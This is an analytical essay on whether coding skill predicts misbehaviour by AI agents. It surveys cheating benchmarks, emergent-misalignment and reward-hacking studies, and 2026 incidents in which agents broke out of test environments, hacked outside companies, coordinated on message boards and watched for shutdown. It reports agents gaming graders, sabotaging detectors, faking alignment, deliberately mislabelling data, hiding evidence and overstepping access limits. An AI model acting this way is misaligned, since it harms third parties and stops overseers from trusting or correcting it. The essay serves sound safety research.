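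Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would mean the points fall exactly on a rising line. Huang and colleagues also calculated a score for each scenario from the three aspects it involved, such as self-preservation, hacking and deception. This more specific score had a correlation of 0.57 with the failure rate across all model-scenario pairs.

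A correlation from 13 models is imprecise. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval starts by converting the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.84 / 0.16) ≈ 1.22

The standard error of z is 1/√(13 − 3), or about 0.32, so the interval for z runs from about 0.60 to 1.84. Converting back gives correlations from about 0.54 to 0.95, so the score could account for between 29% and 90% of the variation in failure rates. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent, and five of the 13 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series.

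### How much of this is about coding?

Coding makes up only a small part of the score. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, is one of two tasks that measure autonomy, and autonomy is one of three parts of the capability factor, C, so the benchmark determines a sixth of C. If a model with a C of 0.60 improves from 60% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified and nothing else changes, its C rises to about 0.63 and its overall score rises by about 6%. The 0.84 measures how well the whole set of tasks predicts failures, and coding alone might predict them much less well.

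Huang and colleagues give the factor scores only in charts, so readers can't use the published numbers to calculate how well the capability factor alone predicts failures. They state that capability alone cannot explain the differences in risk. In their clearest example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but GPT-5.2 had fairly low failure rates while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure. They attribute the difference to monitoring evasion.

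Capability still seems to matter among weaker models. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, knew nearly as much about hazardous subjects as the others but was much worse at hacking and autonomous work. Larger models tended to have higher overall scores, but among the top models the scores did not rise steadily with capability. This is roughly what one would expect if these failures require a minimum level of capability that nearly all leading models already have.

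Three of the Qwen models in the study can work with or without written reasoning, which allows a comparison within the same model. Turning reasoning on generally improved their capabilities, especially autonomy, and raised their misaligned-motive scores by 18% to 33%. Reasoning therefore looks like a shared cause of better performance on long tasks and worse behaviour. But the motive score covers some fairly harmless behaviour, such as asking users to clarify an ambiguous request, which raises a model's curiosity score. The largest effect of reasoning was on pro-AI bias, which is very different from trying to escape human control.

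The simulated cases have a similar weakness, because some of the agents' instructions practically ordered the harmful act. In one scenario, the instructions told an agent analysing malware to store a hidden copy of the dangerous part before deleting the file, so an agent that did this was obeying whoever wrote them. The predictors also overlap with the outcome, which makes some correlation unsurprising. Several of the 29 tasks measure how well a model fools a monitor, and a case counts as a failure only if the monitor is fooled. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed AI companies' own agents.

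I find the study's attempt to reduce the risk more informative than its correlation. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good behaviour in the areas where its motives had scored worst. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, only fell from 72.9 to 72.5. When they also told the monitor which tricks the model was best at, failures fell to 22%. A developer can therefore make a model misbehave less without making it noticeably worse at programming.

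### Rankings of badly behaved models

An earlier study, *AgentMisalignment* (Naik, Quinn and colleagues, 2025), did find that more capable agents misbehaved more on average. It placed agents in realistic settings where they could avoid oversight, resist being shut down or seek power, without telling them to do so. However, the personality that the instructions gave an agent sometimes affected misbehaviour more than the choice of model did.

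Newer comparisons don't show such a clear pattern. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) ran ten models through 35 simulated office jobs, 25 times each. During routine tasks, the model came across a threat to its position, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to respond improperly. The gap between the best- and worst-behaved models was 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. These are all capable models, so differences in ability can't easily explain such a large gap.

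The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

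The table combines results from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
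| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 gives weak evidence that models that code better misbehave more. The two are about equally capable on Epoch AI's index, and Claude, which seems to be the better programmer, cheated five times as often. But the difference is only 3.3 percentage points, and a single scenario could account for all of it, because an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a 4% cheating rate.

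The differences further down the table are too large for that explanation. They also count against the claim that better coding models are more dangerous, because two of the strongest models available cheat least. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies may have worked harder than others to prevent cheating, in which case the table reflects training choices more than ability.

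The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view after testing five models on hacking exercises. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action that an agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. All five models attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

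With 475 runs, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training techniques, including those meant to make a model behave well, substantially affect how much it cheats. The figures are minimums because AISI's automated monitor can miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known shortcuts in command-line and coding tasks, so a program can reliably detect whether an agent takes one.

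### Different tests, different culprits

A model may look well behaved on one test but not on another. AISI found GPT-5.6 Sol fairly typical of OpenAI's models, but METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, Forkast reports. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that at least one of 13 leading models took none of the available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading code.

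Li and colleagues measured this disagreement by running 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and comparing the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10, no more agreement than one would expect by chance. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the benchmarks covered different risks, including obeying harmful requests and following instructions hidden in web pages. Still, a correlation between coding ability and misbehaviour on one of these benchmarks might well not appear on another.

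Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what one evaluation was measuring and adapt to it, but it guessed completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. A more capable model would presumably guess right more often. If so, its measured rate of misbehaviour could fall while its behaviour outside tests stayed the same.

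### Cheating on hard tasks

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on how hard its task is. METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Developers usually report much lower rates because they include easier tasks. OpenAI measured how often three successive models lied about having completed an impossible programming task. The rate fell from 10% to 7%, then rose to 29% for GPT-5.5, the newest of the three.

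Some of the cheating in METR's tests was elaborate. One agent, told to speed up a program, disabled the timer instead. Another was supposed to rebuild a program from scratch but tried to make its version secretly run the original and copy the output. A third came across the correct answer by accident and made its submission less precise so that it wouldn't look suspicious.

If agents cheat mostly when they can't do the work, greater coding ability should reduce cheating on any fixed set of tasks. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of the tasks it could solve honestly and 40% of those it couldn't. If those rates stay the same as the agent improves, its chance of cheating on each task it becomes able to solve falls from 40% to 1%.

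| Invented case | Tasks it could solve honestly | Tasks on which it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 60% | 17% |
| Newer agent, same tasks | 95% | 3% |
| Newer agent, harder tasks | 60% | 17% |

The newer agent's propensity to cheat has not changed, even though it looks far more honest on the old test. When given harder work, it cheats as often as its predecessor did. This may partly explain why the strongest models do so well in Gray Swan's tracker, which uses ordinary tasks, while METR saw so much cheating on its hardest tasks. Low cheating rates on old benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave on the work people will want it to do.

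Cheating can distort the comparison in the opposite direction too, because successful cheating raises capability scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. If a coding benchmark has the same weakness and nobody checks for cheating, its best-scoring models will tend to be the ones that cheat most. Coding scores would then correlate with misbehaviour even if honest coding ability were unrelated to it.

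### Training on insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on whether training on code can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples said anything about AI, power or harming people.

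They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

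Their control experiments make it unlikely that programming practice caused the misalignment. A model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. All three models had practised writing code, two of them the same insecure code, but only the misaligned model was trained on examples in which the assistant appeared to be deceiving the person it was helping. The usual explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and applied it to other situations.

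In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a certain marker. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and behaved normally otherwise, so someone who tested it without knowing the marker would have missed the problem.

The experiment measured the model's written answers to questions, which are quite different from harmful actions by an agent. All of the training data was also bad, whereas most real coding data is fine.

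### Learning to cheat in coding exercises

AI companies don't normally train models on deliberately sabotaged code, but they do reward them for passing programming tests, and a model that is rewarded for cheating during training learns to cheat more. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully, because models can otherwise settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

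In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested what happens when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks. They first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program quit early with the code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing ones they knew allowed such cheats. They did not train it to deceive or sabotage anyone.

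The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The detectors it produced were 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

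The researchers then tried Anthropic's standard safety training, which uses ordinary conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. This is probably the study's most worrying result for anyone assessing a coding agent, because chatting with the model would have falsely reassured them.

Three remedies worked better. One was to stop the model from cheating during training, and another was to use more varied situations in the safety training. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. With this prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

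The inoculation results closely match those of Betley and colleagues. In both experiments, the model wrote the same bad code whether or not it had permission, but its misbehavior spread beyond the code mostly when it didn't. The cause therefore seems to be rewarding the model for working against the apparent purpose of a task, rather than teaching it to program or even to write bad programs.

The model in Anthropic's study learned how to cheat from the documents, and the researchers had picked exercises with known weaknesses. In normal training, it would have had to find the cheats itself. More capable models are presumably better at that, and 80,000 Hours argues that training offers more opportunities to trick the grader as tasks become harder to check. Coding progress and misbehaviour would then share a cause, because companies improve agents at long projects by training them on long projects,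 whose results are hardest to check. A company with better checks could improve coding ability without encouraging cheating.

### How far does cheating spread?

An Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, InternetUA reports.

Training on petty cheating can also lead to worse cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, its rate of cheating on tasks where this would cause significant harm rose from 28% to 78%. In a version trained only on tasks without any oversight, the rate of evading oversight in order to cheat rose from 23% to 50%. The model already cheated fairly often before this training, so the training strengthened an existing tendency.

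Cheating can spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. The agents were later given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started from an empty record. Most agents copied cheats even when they were labeled as rejected.

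These agents ran on the same models and had the same coding ability. They differed only in what they had seen. A single cheating rate for a model can therefore mislead, because the rate depends so much on circumstances. This matters especially in large coding projects, where many agents may work from the same files and see one another's shortcuts.

### Does cheating reveal an agent's own aims?

An agent that cheats uses a method nobody authorised, so cheating counts as self-directed action. It is less clear whether the agent has also adopted its own goal, and people interpret the same evidence in two ways.

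One interpretation is that agents cheat because they have learned to finish whatever task they are given, even if that means breaking rules when they get stuck. This would explain why cheating is so common on hard tasks, and why METR saw so much of it but knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. According to secureainow, METR didn't conclude that the agents had coherent long-term goals.

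Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and, in the strictest version, warned them that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and thought this could be partly because some genuinely misunderstood the rules.

On the other reading, cheating is evidence that the agent is pursuing something other than what it was asked for. Someone who asks for a faster program does not want the agent to tamper with the timer. Tampering makes more sense if the agent is pursuing a good grade or the appearance of success, an aim nobody assigned it. Concealment also supports this reading. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Anthropic found that a model facing a hard puzzle had tricked the checking program with an exploit that then erased itself.

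Some models also cheat even when they know the rules. AISI sometimes saw a model consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. Under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, eight of the 22 models still passed exercises by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. One of the studies summarised in *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of july 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 focused increasingly on its grader during training meant to improve its capabilities. This is fairly direct evidence that such training can teach a model to aim for the grade.

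I think most cheating is better evidence that an agent wants a high score than that it is overeager to complete the user's task, but it is weak evidence of any goal that lasts beyond the task. An agent that wanted long-term power would have reason to cheat on a hard test, but so would an agent that only wanted to pass, so more examples of cheating do little to distinguish the two. Cases where agents gave up a good result to protect something else would be more informative.

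In a few cases, models have appeared to pursue aims of their own. The same July summary describes a study in which AI judges based on Claude had to label other models' behaviour for use in training. When the correct label would have trained away behaviour the judges endorsed, they knowingly gave the wrong one up to 86% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a separate case, secretly sabotaged research it objected to. Eagerness to complete the assigned task can't explain either case, because the models failed at the task on purpose. Still, preserving a value or blocking a piece of research is very different from seeking power.

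Even an agent that cares only about its current task could threaten human control. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account for it had no credit left. Claude reasoned that the grader would check only the results, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Agents often work under limits on computing power, and having more would make them more likely to finish the job. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment.

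An agent has a reason to keep extra resources and avoid interruption for as long as its task lasts. Better coding agents get longer assignments, so this motive can last a month instead of two hours. The longer the task, the harder it is to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is seeking power for its own sake or only to finish its work.

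## What do real incidents with AI agents show?

Simulated cases do not show whether agents would overstep the same limits when acting on real systems. In 2026, agents did overstep them on real systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). As far as investigators can tell, most were trying to complete an assigned task, or to look as if they had. The cases differ much more in the skill they required than in the agents' apparent motives.

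### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must write a working attack on software with a known flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, and it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained login details and some internal data.

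In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

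OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could get it to pass them on tasks they couldn't do. In both explanations, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

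Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the other agents. This looks like a shared goal that nobody had assigned, although some of these agents thought they had already ruined their own chances and so had little to lose.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would check how they got it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents spent days worrying about a check that didn't exist, which fits METR's earlier finding that agents were much better at hacking than at strategy.

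Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert the previous day. But its monitoring had picked up related activity weeks earlier. On 27 June, staff traced a suspicious signal to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, and decided that the run could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal software store. Staff took the store offline, fixed some weaknesses and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

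Once OpenAI realised what had happened, it shut down the message boards within hours and stopped all use of the main model involved by 25 July. The harm OpenAI describes is far below the $1.4 billion minimum that Stix and colleagues set for calling an incident loss of control. METR had judged in the spring that agents could not keep a large hidden operation going against an active investigation. The incident doesn't contradict that, because nobody was investigating for most of it.

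### Tests on the open internet

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to solve simulated hacking challenges. It disabled some safety filters and deliberately gave the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of containment to reach outside targets. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. This took manipulation as well as programming skill.

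AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems within about an hour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic had four similar cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious software package and Claude Opus 4.7 attacking a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic found the cases by searching its records,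 one of them months later. It saw no attempt to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases Claude tried to stop the task.

### Agents on a volunteer wiki

Agents also crossed boundaries on tasks unrelated to hacking. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, outside researchers describe about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look things up on the web without writing to any pages, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and sometimes posed as its moderators.

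The site's owner noticed and deleted messages. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that OpenAI also knew, because visits from OpenAI's network addresses came just before the activity stopped, and thinks OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in. The public found out when the researchers published their report on 4 September. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the activity for weeks. Fortune (2026) then reported that researchers had found similar activity on other websites, apparently also by OpenAI's agents.

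The known harm is mostly nuisance for the volunteers. Still, the case rules out one simple explanation for the other incidents, that agents attack real systems only when someone has asked them to practise attacking.

### Claude on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour significantly less serious than the earlier cyber incidents.

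| Case | Assigned task | Boundary crossed | Skills used | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Write attacks on test software | Isolation; another company's systems | Finding new flaws, hacking, coordination | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Private code, login details and some data taken |
| AISI tests | Solve simulated hacking challenges | Real people and organisations | Programming, manipulation | AISI's security team | None found outside contained effects |
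| Anthropic's cyber tests | Solve simulated hacking challenges | Real organisations' systems | Hacking | Anthropic, by searching records | Unauthorised access |
| German wiki | Look up answers on the web | Ban on writing to the internet | Web use, coordination | The site's owner | Thousands of unwanted posts |
| Claude on real websites | Various evaluations and internal work | Access limits; a sensitive form | From filling in a form to basic hacking | Anthropic | Minimal |

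In the first four cases, as far as anyone can tell, the agents were still trying to do the assigned task or get a good score on it. The October cases are more varied, but most seem to involve an agent working around an obstacle.

### Skill and pressure

The Hugging Face break-in depended on skills close to software engineering. Agents found previously unknown flaws and wrote programs to exploit them. OpenAI's records from the weeks before show that on 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open, because it had no internet access. After a long time looking for a solution, it tried to get online and failed. By 26 May, other agents under the same pressure to finish were succeeding, because they had better techniques and information that their peers had posted.

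Skill doesn't explain why the agents tried, though. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible, because the known flaw can't actually be used for an attack. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

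(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the message board. Agents that are better at programming have less reason to cheat on hard tasks, but when a task is impossible, greater skill only makes their cheating more effective.

Part of the propensity seems to have come from training on programming. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. The main model in the break-in had also been trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size, played a smaller part. Comparing the two models can't separate the effect of persistence from that of capability, because OpenAI also considered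 the main model more capable than anything it had released.

OpenAI later produced the best evidence on missing limits by repeating ExploitGym with the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products. The models had the same hacking skill as before, but their tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but even a tenfold reduction would be large.

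### Incidents that took little coding skill

Two of the cases suggest that incidents don't always require strong coding skills, so companies that watch only the models that code best could miss some. In one case, which Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Filling in a web form takes almost no programming skill. The other case involved posting answers on a public wiki, which takes little more.

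A safety rule that exempted AI systems with weaker coding skills from monitoring could therefore miss incidents like these. But Claude and OpenAI's agents can program, so these cases don't show how a system with little coding ability would behave.

Coding and hacking skill seem to affect how serious an incident can become more than whether one happens. The form and the wiki posts did little known harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into systems whose owners had tried to keep them out, skillfully enough that their developer took a week to find out.

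### METR's collection and the Senate hearing

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by the autumn METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR (2026) rates incidents on overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Neither scale measures technical skill or harm, so an agent that lies about a trivial task can score high on deceptiveness.

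The Hugging Face agents would score high on both overreach and deceptiveness. Anthropic's cyber incidents would score low on deceptiveness, but their overreach is harder to rate because Claude's instructions were wrong about whether its targets were real.

METR's president, Chris Painter, described the Hugging Face incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He argued that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his account of agents that found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the Hugging Face break-in an "offshoot" of that larger project.

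This is less alarming because OpenAI's report found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders. An agent that hides its cheating from a grader has not necessarily tried to escape human oversight, though it may be practising many of the same skills.

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that these investigations would include running the models involved and analysing their training data. Access to the models and data matters because transcripts show what an agent did, but OpenAI needed its training records to trace where the habit came from.

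### Is "rogue" the right word?

Several accounts of the incidents don't fit the title of the Senate hearing, "Rogue AI", which suggests a system that has abandoned its instructions to follow its own plans. The Next Web stressed that the cause of Anthropic's cases "was not a model deciding to break out", and Anthropic found that Claude never stopped trying to solve the exercises it had been given. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, used "rogue" in the headline but called the wiki episode an "accidental cyberattack". If agents are pursuing the goals people gave them, the obvious remedies are solvable tasks, clearer instructions and properly sealed test environments.

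The reply is that an assignment limits the methods an agent may use as well as the goal. A contractor who burgles a rival's office to win a bid is pursuing the employer's goal, but the employer has still lost control of what the contractor does. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident a "clear warning shot" because the agents chose a target and attacked it from start to finish outside their developer's intentions. This reasoning applies whether or not the agents had a goal of their own.

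Anthropic also calls its models' actions misaligned, and it tested whether Claude's belief that the targets were simulated explained them. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. It may still have suspected a test, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do if it were sure the situation was real. But mistaken belief seems to explain less of the behaviour than the configuration error suggests.

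These incidents are poor evidence of long-term ambitions, as the critics say, but even a short task can make oversight matter to an agent. According to collusion.wiki, the agents on the German wiki set up signals to find out when their runs would end. That is harmless in itself, but an agent that tracks when it will be shut down has part of what it would need to avoid shutdown.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

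The published cases can't show whether incidents per task rise with coding ability, partly because companies decide what to publish. Liu reports that at the hearing Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many incidents may never become public. Covino and colleagues think even the Hugging Face break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law. A senator's letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases (2026), cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

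Counts also depend on how thorough the search is and what qualifies as an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cyber incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents across several companies, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. The counts of four, 44 and tens of thousands can all be accurate because each uses a different definition.

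The choice of denominator matters just as much. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are about 8%, a rate nearly 4,000 times as high. Painter told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, which would mean 7% joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues put the number launched in the tens of thousands, which would lower the share to less than 4%. These figures come from different models, tasks and permissions, so they don't show which company's agents behave worst.

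Growing use can also make incidents more common when agents are behaving better. The number of published incidents is

tasks × incidents per task × share that someone finds and publishes.

Suppose agents do a million tasks one year, one task in 10,000 leads to an incident, and 10% of incidents become public. That gives 10 published incidents. The next year, agents do five million tasks, one in 20,000 leads to an incident, and 40% of incidents become public. The published total rises to 100, although the incident rate per task has halved.

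Comparing models is also hard because companies give their strongest models the hardest tasks and the widest access. OpenAI, for example, was testing its most capable models on hacking with some safeguards off. A weaker model would seldom get that assignment, so its lack of incidents would partly reflect easier work.

AISI's tests avoid some of this because they put several models through cyber evaluations under permissive conditions. The 122 runs covered seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two actions occurred in at most two of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, so Mythos 5 was responsible for at least eight. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had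 about 17, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in roughly half of its runs.

The other five models never did this, but 17 runs are too few to rule it out. A model that overstepped in 10% of runs would still have about a one in six chance of not doing so in 17 runs. Even the high rate for Mythos 5 could come from its hacking skill, its training or the way it responded to these particular challenges.

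## Does coding ability work as an early warning in safety frameworks?

AI companies want to know which models need stricter controls before something goes wrong, and the largest have published safety frameworks that match dangerous abilities with precautions. Coding ability suits this purpose because a company can measure it cheaply before releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both built early rules around it. Their rules and Google DeepMind's now focus more narrowly on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

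### From autonomy to automated research

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put coding, research and replication on a single scale called model autonomy. A model rated "Medium" could reliably complete well-specified coding tasks that experts would find valuable, and was close to being able to copy itself out of a tightly controlled setting. A model rated "High" could do open-ended machine-learning research on OpenAI's own code, and could survive and replicate with little help if told to. A single scale only works if these abilities arrive together, so the framework made the general-skill view part of OpenAI's safety policy.

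OpenAI split the scale up in April 2025. In the new version, a model is rated High for "AI self-improvement" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of risks that it studies without binding thresholds.

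Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, separated autonomy from machine-learning research. A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. The September 2025 version no longer includes this level. Its research levels cover AI progress substantially faster than in the past and full automation of research teams' work. For misalignment, DeepMind asks whether a model understands its situation well enough and is stealthy enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. This part, which DeepMind calls exploratory, addresses loss of control more directly than the research levels do, but ordinary coding tests barely measure stealth.

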